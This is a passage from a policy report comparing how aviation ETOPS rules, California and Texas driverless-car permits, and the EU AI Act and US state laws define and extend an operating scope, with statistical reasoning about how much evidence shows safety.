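A fleet with exactly 250,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours has had only five shutdowns, so luck has a large effect on whether an aircraft passes. If the true rate were 0.04, twice the limit, the fleet would still have about a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer shutdowns. If the true rate were exactly 0.02, the aircraft would meet the limit but have nearly a 40 per cent chance of failing because its fleet had six or more shutdowns.

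The test for more than 180 minutes is weaker still, because a fleet with that many hours is allowed at most two shutdowns. An aircraft with twice the permitted shutdown rate would pass about one time in eight. But a manufacturer seeking such a long limit may have far more hours than that.

The record also provides almost no direct evidence about double failures. The 250,000 hours amount to roughly 16,000 eight-hour flights, and at the calculated risk, thousands of fleets with that much flying would have no double failure. The FAA has to infer the risk from single shutdowns, so its estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the engines fail independently.

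Airlines with few aircraft have a similar problem after approval. In an FAA example, an airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, would accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. A single shutdown would put its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, for the next twelve months. An airline with a hundred of the same aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore won't withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It examines the causes, and may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval if the shutdowns point to a common fault in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights. This is fairer to small airlines, but it makes enforcement of the limit depend on the FAA's judgement.

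### Early ETOPS and the Boeing 777

A new aircraft has no service record. A fleet of 25 twins, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 500 days to reach 250,000 engine-hours. Boeing designed the 777 for long ocean routes and did not want its customers to wait, so the FAA wrote special conditions in 1994 that let analysis and testing take the place of a service record. The 2007 rule made this method, known as early ETOPS, available to other manufacturers.

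The manufacturer must list relevant faults in its earlier aircraft and show how the new design avoids them. It must also design the engines to meet the same shutdown rates and test any technology that is new to it. Engineers run the engine in its complete casing, then take it apart and look for wear. The manufacturer also flies full-length ETOPS routes, including the longest permitted diversions on one engine. In at least two of these diversions, the same engine must run at maximum continuous thrust. Throughout the programme, the manufacturer reports problems to the FAA and proposes corrections.

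The 777 entered service in June 1995 with 180-minute approval in the United States. European regulators at first allowed only 120 minutes and required a year of service before airlines could exceed that limit.

The main objection to early ETOPS is that no affordable test programme can measure a shutdown rate this low. Appendix K also allows a combined method, which accepts 15,000 engine-hours of service if the manufacturer completes most of the early ETOPS tests. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, the expected number of shutdowns in that time is 0.3. An engine with five times that rate would still have about a 22 per cent chance of having none. The approval therefore depends on engineers finding design faults, including faults that no earlier aircraft had. A test aircraft is also new and probably better maintained than the same model after ten years with an airline.

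Oversight after approval is also weaker in one way, because the numerical limits on engine shutdowns do not apply when there is the least evidence about a new aircraft. European regulators complained that a single early shutdown could put such an aircraft in breach. The FAA answered that the rule requiring manufacturers to keep the world fleet below the limits does not apply to an early ETOPS aircraft until it has 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA still receives reports of problems during this period and can order corrections.

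The argument for early ETOPS is that it directly tests the danger on longer routes, where one engine may have to run for hours at high power after the other fails. This rarely happens on short routes, so even a long service record there is little evidence of how an engine would perform.

In 2003 a United Airlines 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles had to shut down an engine over the Pacific, and it flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. This is encouraging, but one safe diversion proves little, because at a rate of 0.02 failures per 1,000 engine hours the remaining engine would fail in only about one such diversion in 17,000.

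Boeing designed the 787 for ETOPS from the start, but battery failures still grounded it in 2013. DeSantis concludes that regulators should apply ETOPS methods to new technologies such as lithium-ion batteries. But the grounding also suggests that engineers can miss a new kind of fault before passengers fly, even on an aircraft designed for ETOPS.

### The shorter limit for some 787s in 2018

Some 787s have Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. By early 2018, several engines of one version, Package C, had failed within a year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce worked out that certain compressor blades vibrated strongly at high thrust, at particular temperatures and altitudes. The vibration caused fatigue that built up and could break a blade.

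This was much more dangerous on a diversion than in ordinary flight. When one engine of a twin stops, the crew increases the thrust of the other, often to the maximum it can sustain. On these aircraft, that could cause hours of the damaging vibration in an engine whose blades might already be cracked. The first failure therefore made a second more likely. If it made the second a hundred times as likely, a double failure would also be a hundred times as likely, while the fleet's ordinary shutdown rate would hardly change.

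The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect on April 17, the day it was published, without the usual period for public comment. Airlines had three days to put the new limits in their flight manuals. The directive banned ETOPS altogether for three versions of the engine. For the others, it cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), a trade press report. The directive also set maximum weights, which fell as the forecast temperature rose, and banned ETOPS flights in the hottest conditions. A lighter aircraft needs less thrust, so these limits presumably kept the remaining engine away from the dangerous vibration.

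The engines powered about a quarter of the world's 787s, but the directive covered only 14 aircraft registered in the United States. Airlines could keep flying the others on routes closer to airports. The FAA estimated a cost of about $85 per aircraft for paperwork, but left out the much larger cost to airlines of rerouting flights or using other aircraft. By contrast, the FDA took eleven months to remove breast cancer from bevacizumab's label after formally proposing to do so. ETOPS permission was easier to narrow because the danger was clear, and because a limit in minutes can be lowered without taking the product away.

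The FAA described the directive as temporary while Rolls-Royce developed a modification. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019) shows that the FAA was still dealing with the same blades in January 2019. It is unclear when each version regained its full limit.

The 787 also shows why regulators need to keep examining the causes of engine failures after approval. The blades broke on ordinary flights, but only an engineering analysis showed the risk they posed during a diversion. If regulators had considered only the shutdown rate, they might have left the 330-minute limit in place until an aircraft lost both engines.

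### Whether ETOPS made engines more reliable

The FAA says that before ETOPS began in 1985, it considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA attributes the drop to better designs and vigorous maintenance, which manufacturers and airlines pursued to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits.

ETOPS could plausibly have made engines more reliable, because a manufacturer that wants approval has to find the cause of each shutdown and propose a correction, and it loses sales if its record is poor. But engines were improving before ETOPS. DeSantis reports that the permitted time between overhauls of jet engines rose from 1,000 hours in 1958 to 8,000 in 1968. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also became more reliable after 1985, although ETOPS did not apply to them at the time. The FAA thinks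 they benefited from improvements made for twins, which is likely where the engines were similar. All engines could equally have improved without ETOPS, and nobody has a comparison group of engines developed without it.

Manufacturers don't have to correct every fault once the world fleet's rate is at or below the target. In 1990, after airlines objected to constant upgrades, the FAA stopped requiring new upgrades on approved aircraft unless the engines missed the target or some other unsafe condition arose.

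The safety record is good, but it can't settle the question either. DeSantis says that no ETOPS flight has crashed because of a danger that ETOPS was meant to prevent. By 2011 Boeing's twins had made more than 7 million ETOPS flights. A rate of 2 double failures per 100 million flights would lead us to expect only about 0.14 double failures in 7 million flights, so having no crashes would be unsurprising even if the true risk were several times higher.

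DeSantis also excludes the British Airways 777 that landed short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because the plane was already near an airport. Ice had restricted the fuel supply to both engines. Everyone survived, but the same fault over the middle of an ocean could have killed them all. The shutdown rate does not capture this kind of fault, in which a single cause affects both engines.

DeSantis, citing Boeing, says that ETOPS maintenance also improved safety on ordinary flights. The FAA agreed in 2007 that applying ETOPS requirements to all long-range aircraft would make every engine more reliable, but it did not require the maintenance programme for aircraft with three or four engines. Their operators argued that the programme was too expensive and that 35 years of safe flying showed it was unnecessary. The FAA accepted that these aircraft had enough spare engines, since its model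 implied that a four-engine aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.1 was as safe from independent failures as a twin with a rate of 0.01.

The FAA extended its rules on diversion planning to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport, because fires, medical emergencies and losses of cabin pressure can happen on any aircraft. Boeing had calculated that a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves could be unable to reach either end if it lost cabin pressure midway, because it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would burn too much fuel. The FAA now requires such aircraft to carry enough fuel to reach an airport in between.

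## Driving records and new areas for driverless cars

An airline can use its record on shorter routes to qualify for longer ones, and companies that run driverless taxis hope to use a good record in one city to qualify in the next. Their cars are an AI system already in public use, with a written operating scope. In California, a company needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to widen that scope.

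A driverless car's written scope is called its operational design domain. California's definition, quoted in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers area, time of day, roads, speeds and weather. The company chooses the domain and, in California, must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it, whereas a drug company can't guarantee that a pill will be used only within its approved scope.

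### Two permissions in California

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The rules it adopted in April 2026, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, bar a company from making any of these changes until the DMV approves them:

- adding a geographic area;
- adding a type of road;
- raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour;
- changing the days or hours of operation;
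- lifting a restriction, such as one on driving in fog;
- adding a make or model of vehicle;
- changing the level of automation.

For an ordinary car, the company must first drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the new domain. It must also update its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. The DMV approves the change if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV measures a speed increase from the speed approved in the permit, so a company can't go from 35 to 65 miles an hour in unapproved steps of ten.

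The list does not include a larger fleet, which is consistent with other cases, since regulators generally do not require a new review when only use grows. It also does not include a new version of the driving software. That is more surprising, because the software drives the car, and a company that rewrote the software in an infusion pump would at least have to consider whether it needed a new clearance.

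The CPUC decides whether the company may charge passengers. The company submits an updated passenger safety plan, including how riders call for help, and CPUC staff check that the plan is complete. Waymo has expanded its paid driverless service three times this way, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| What Waymo added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
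|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and large areas around Los Angeles and San Francisco, plus a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

The third approval shows a weakness in dividing the work between the DMV and the CPUC. In December 2025, a month after the DMV had agreed to the expansion, a power cut in San Francisco left more than 60 Waymo cars stuck in traffic, as Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports. San Diego's public transport agency then protested to the CPUC that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during such disruptions, but they ruled the protest out of scope because road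 safety is the DMV's responsibility. The CPUC therefore made its decision after the power cut but had no authority over the problem. The DMV had that authority and could still have restricted Waymo's permit, but nothing required it to review its earlier approval.

The second permission, from the CPUC, also controls fares more than exposure to risk. Waymo began carrying passengers for free in the Ojai in June 2026, two months before the CPUC's approval.

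### One authorisation for all of Texas

Texas began enforcing its authorisation requirement for commercial driverless vehicles only on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists requirements that include obeying traffic law, carrying a recording device and being able to reach a safe state if the system fails. None of these is tied to a place, so a company authorised to operate in Austin can apparently start in Houston without a new decision. Waymo was serving the public in four Texas cities by August 2026.

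Texas relies more than California on oversight after cars begin operating. The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a process for the public to report serious safety concerns. Waymo's record can't show whether California's extra steps prevent crashes, because the company runs its cars in both states and can correct a fault across the whole fleet.

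### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They compared these with crash rates for human drivers, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was 96 per cent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

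Later figures come from Waymo. In August 2026 a company spokesperson put the reduction in serious-injury collisions at 94 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The article also reports more than 220 million driverless miles.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the streets where the company has mostly driven. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the mileage comes from the company, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Crash rates also miss other kinds of harm, such as the harm a car may cause by blocking an ambulance. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear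 pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders", according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

Raw crash counts are even less useful because they don't account for mileage. By November 19, 2026, Waymo cars had been in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles reported in California that year, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That share mostly reflects that Waymo runs most of the state's driverless cars.

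### How many miles show that a car is safe

Suppose a car averages *r* fatal crashes per mile. If crashes are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e* to the power of −*rn*, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles with no fatal crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. Measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

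| Miles without the event | Highest rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 25,000 (California's test for a wider domain) | 12,000 |
| 61.5 million | 4.9 |
| 220 million | 1.4 |
| 275 million | 1.1 |

The second row gives the miles Waymo has driven in California since 2023, as counted by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, and the third gives its total as of August 2026. Even with no deaths, 220 million miles would have fallen a little short of Kalra and Paddock's test. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In both crashes someone else ran into the car, but the human figure of 1.09 also counts deaths regardless of blame. With two deaths in 220 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate rises to about 2.9 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's record isn't yet enough to show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths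 per mile than human drivers are. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

The first row matters most for widening the domain. Human drivers had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures. A company that drove its 25,000 test miles without a crash would therefore have ruled out only crash rates more than about 60 times the human rate. The test can reveal faults that occur every few thousand miles, such as misreading a local road marking. For anything rarer, the DMV has to rely on the safety case, much as the FAA relies on engineering analysis when it approves a new twin-engine aircraft for long routes before the aircraft has a service record.

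All these bounds hold only if the next miles are like the last ones. Suppose a fleet has 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets but twice as many on motorways, where it drives 5 per cent of its miles. If humans crash equally often on both, the fleet's overall record will still be 71 per cent better than theirs. That average is a poor guide to the fleet's safety on motorways, and it would get worse if the fleet did more of its driving there.

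### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, applied in November 2021 for permission to charge for driverless rides, and the permission took effect in June 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. At first it covered part of San Francisco at night. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at all hours, over the objections of city officials, who said driverless cars were getting in the way of firefighters. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

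On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

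The wider permission probably did not create the fault. The crash happened downtown in the evening, outside the hours of the original paid service, but Cruise could already carry passengers there without charging them. When it recalled its software in November 2023, Cruise estimated that a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the higher rate, a 25,000-mile test would have had a 0.25 per cent chance of encountering one. A regulator can learn about such a rare fault only from the company's analysis or from an accident, so Cruise's incomplete account was especially damaging.

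### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then reported about twenty such incidents since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The district reported more incidents after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

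Waymo began public service in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, but it had already driven for years in Phoenix, which also has school buses, and the recall covered its cars in every city. Expanding to new cities therefore seems to have exposed the fault rather than caused it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could count violations that might have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Waymo's crash statistics could not have shown the problem, because they don't include cars that pass a bus without a collision.

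The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and the company declined. This would have slightly reduced Waymo's hours and area, but the district couldn't require it because Texas law doesn't let local bodies regulate driverless cars. California's cities can't regulate them either, though the state's DMV can restrict a company's hours and streets.

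### From city streets to freeways

The clearest example of a new domain exposing a fault is Waymo's move onto freeways (motorways). Waymo had tested on California's freeways since at least August 2024 and opened them to passengers in November 2025, according to UA.News' *Kalifornia zakazuje Waymo przejazdów robotaksówkami po autostradach* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. Its good record on city streets was a poor guide to its performance there, because its biggest advantage over human drivers was at intersections, which freeways don't have. Freeway roadworks also involve closed ramps and workers beside fast traffic.

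In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, as ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported. Its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The company recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It resumed freeway rides in late July.

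The CPUC was considering whether a company that changes its domain should have to attest again to 30 days of on-road driving. Los Angeles's transport department wanted this for new types of road such as freeways. The CPUC's proposed decision of September 4 rejected the idea because established companies already have on-road experience. It is unclear whether the commission has adopted that decision. Its reasoning treats experience on one kind of road as experience on another. Still, 30 more days would probably not have caught the fault, since Waymo had tested on freeways for more than a year and had not fixed it before passengers rode there.

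In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Bans Waymo Self-Driving Cars From State Freeways Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The ban did not affect Waymo's service on other streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless operation in 2023.

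California's application form already asks companies to name conditions, such as construction zones, in which their cars can't drive reliably. But listing a condition helps only if the car can recognise it, and these cars did not recognise that the road was closed.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem, and the rules set no number of miles for this. If its cars had been entering closed zones once every 500,000 freeway miles, then by the 3/*n* rule Waymo would need 1.5 million freeway miles without an incident to show that the rate had fallen at all. But the ban also covers testing there, and Waymo has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets, so for now it will have to rely largely on simulations and closed tracks.

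## Defining the operating scope of a general-purpose AI model

California could ban Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service running because the company had permission for particular areas and types of road. No authority has approved a general-purpose AI model for a list of tasks, and users keep finding new uses for these models.

Nobody could write a complete list of uses for a chatbot, and a short list would make almost every use off-label. The European Commission faced this difficulty when it had to explain which models count as general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform is "not feasible", and rely mainly on the amount of computing used to train the model.

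### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must do a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself.

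Under the EU AI Act, the scope of a high-risk system is its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider therefore sets the system's scope, partly through its advertising.

An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose is a substantial modification, and the system then needs a new conformity assessment. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, tests this rule on a hypothetical retailer in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of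 candidates. CERRE thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, but finds several smaller ones harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all the jobs it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
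- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and its accuracy changes significantly.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on what the vendor wrote in its first one, because changes it planned for there don't count. CERRE points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the scope. A vendor that described its product as a tool for all hiring and promotion could make more changes later without a new assessment. But it would first have to show that the product met the requirements for all of those uses, which limits the advantage if someone checks the work.

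The rule also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it on data from newer patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. A given risk score now means something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. None of the three systems has had a substantial modification. Boeing's review of the 737 MAX failed in a similar way, because nobody re-examined the old sensors that the new software depended on.

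### Turning a general assistant into a high-risk system

A company can also move a system into the high-risk category by giving it a new purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company then becomes the system's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A firm would do this if it connected a general chatbot to a program for ranking CVs.

The position is less clear if the firm gives all its employees a general assistant and the recruiters start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, because nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment. An AI agent, which can plan and use other software, makes the question harder still, because it might rank candidates as one step in a larger task. CERRE attributes these problems to the lack of a baseline. A general assistant that is not high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved purpose to compare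 its current use with.

The EU amended these rules in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives developers a reason to put such a clause in their terms, and a firm that ignores the clause will have to assess a system it knows little about. Companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and help they will provide.

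The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties until late 2027 or 2028, so nobody yet knows how regulators will apply these triggers. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule on substantial modification. As a safeguard, it suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a large one. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's project, and they would benefit from a lenient reading of the rule. The periodic check is still a good idea, and the FAA already has to count earlier changes when it judges a new one.

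### Retraining someone else's model

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. For example, providers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, and reduce the risks.

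Other companies often retrain these models for their own purposes, a process called fine-tuning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold for such a change is retraining that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

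If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company that retrained it with 10²⁴ operations would have used less than 2 per cent of that amount. To become a provider, it would need to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, a third of the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead. The company would then become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the amount that would apply if it knew the original figure.

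The European Commission set the threshold as a proportion because adding the same data to a larger model takes more computing. It concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold today. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers the burden.

The test measures the computing used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that companies adapting a model can create or amplify risks by improving its capabilities or compromising its safety features. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computing, and connecting it to new tools takes no training. Several companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original computing, and apparently none would become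 a provider. The Commission could still act, since the threshold is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the changes.

When the original provider updates its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model as long as it derives from the same large initial training run. The provider must keep its documents current and continue to assess systemic risk, more thoroughly before key decisions. It does not need the Commission's agreement to release the update.

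The guidelines come closest to recertification in a rule about exemptions. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. The provider may not base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with dangerous capabilities still poses the risk and that safeguards only manage it.

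### Three state laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the report must include the model's intended uses. This is a rudimentary scope statement, but the developer may word it as broadly as it likes, and nobody has to approve it.

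SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also does not define a "material modification" of a developer's safety framework. Aviation regulators have written long guidance on what makes a change "significant" and still disagree with manufacturers about it, so leaving "substantially modified" undefined gives AI developers a great deal of discretion.

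Under California's SB 53, deployment means giving a model to third parties, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers*. A developer can therefore use a new model throughout its own business without publishing a report. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it must cover internal use.

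The final, amended version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to assess and disclose risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so New York's trigger is probably close to California's.

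Illinois SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), also lists a transparency report before each new or substantially modified model. The audits start in 2028. Lawyers seem to differ on when the reports start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also gives 2028 for the reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the safety framework and audits as starting then.

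| Law | What triggers a new duty | What the company must do | Must wider use wait for an outside decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose, or a new high-risk purpose | Carry out a conformity assessment | Usually not, because the provider assesses itself |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Another company's retraining, normally with over a third of the original computing | Document the change; for systemic-risk models, also notify the Commission and manage the risks | No |
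| California SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably similar to California's | Assess and disclose risks | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report and, separately, undergo annual audits | No |

None of the state laws requires approval before a model is put into use, so an annual audit may reveal that a developer broke its own rules only after the model has been in use for months.

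### Medical products built on language models

US device law sets a threshold for regulation, but applies it to products rather than to the models inside them. A product is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA can infer that intention from advertising and design, as in the Acclarent case. A general chatbot does not become a device just because people ask it about their symptoms, even if the developer knows they do.

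A company that builds the same model into a program sold for detecting sepsis has made a device and generally needs the FDA's permission. Congress exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the reasons themselves. The FDA therefore judges the model only as part of a product with a stated use, such as spotting sepsis in adult hospital patients.

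This works well when the product accepts a fixed set of inputs. A program with a free text box is harder to confine, since a nurse could ask the sepsis detector about a drug dose. The company can try to block such questions, and the FDA can ask how well the blocking works. If the device company rents its model from another developer, it also needs to know when that developer updates the model so that it can decide whether its product needs a new clearance.

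The larger gap is in products that make no medical claim. Two chatbots could give identical advice about chest pain, but only the one advertised for diagnosis would need FDA clearance. The FDA has the same problem with off-label drug use, but the agency reviews each drug once before anyone can buy it.

### Defining scope by use or by capability

A scope based on listed uses is the easiest for customers and courts to understand. An assessor can check it against the developer's contracts and advertising, and against a sample of conversations that shows how people use the model. But the list misses unexpected uses, and the same use can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the system can do. "Customer service" covers both a chatbot that quotes opening hours and one that can refund any order. A developer can get around a list by describing its product as a general assistant, or by forbidding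 risky uses in its terms while doing little to prevent them.

A capability-based definition sets a model's scope by what it can do, whatever its developer intends. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes an example from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The order covered large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The AI developer Anthropic has proposed a lighter rule, under which a company would publish new documentation when it adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model.

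A model's capability is a better guide to its danger than its label is, but capability is harder to measure. A test shows only what the model did with the prompts and tools that the testers gave it, so a low score may reflect a poor test. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold has little reason to look for better prompts. Capability also doesn't measure exposure, because one model could serve ten researchers while another with the same score serves ten million people.

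Laws often use training computation as a substitute for capability because developers can calculate it before training begins. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules based on the characteristics of models may quickly become out of date, and that their criteria may be difficult to update. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead. California requires its technology department to review the definitions in its AI law every year from 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*. Regulating companies avoids arguments about thresholds, but someone would still have to decide which of a company's changes need new evidence.

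### Defining scope by conditions of deployment

The third approach specifies the conditions in which the system operates, as California does for driverless cars. Six conditions seem to matter most for AI.

| Condition | What someone can measure | What it misses | How a company or user could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The number and type of verified accounts | What an approved user does with the system | Sharing accounts, or reselling access inside another product |
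| Tools and permissions | The files, programs and passwords the system can reach | Indirect effects, since a system that can run code can write its own tools | Granting one broad permission, such as running any command |
| Length of unsupervised action | The time or number of steps between human checks | Whether the person checks carefully | Approving everything unread, or splitting a long job into short ones |
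| Number of users or copies | Active accounts and copies running at once | The difference between light and heavy use | Selling through other firms that keep their own counts |
| Safeguards in operation | Whether filters and monitors are running, and how many test attacks they stop | Attacks that nobody has thought of | Keeping a filter but loosening its settings |
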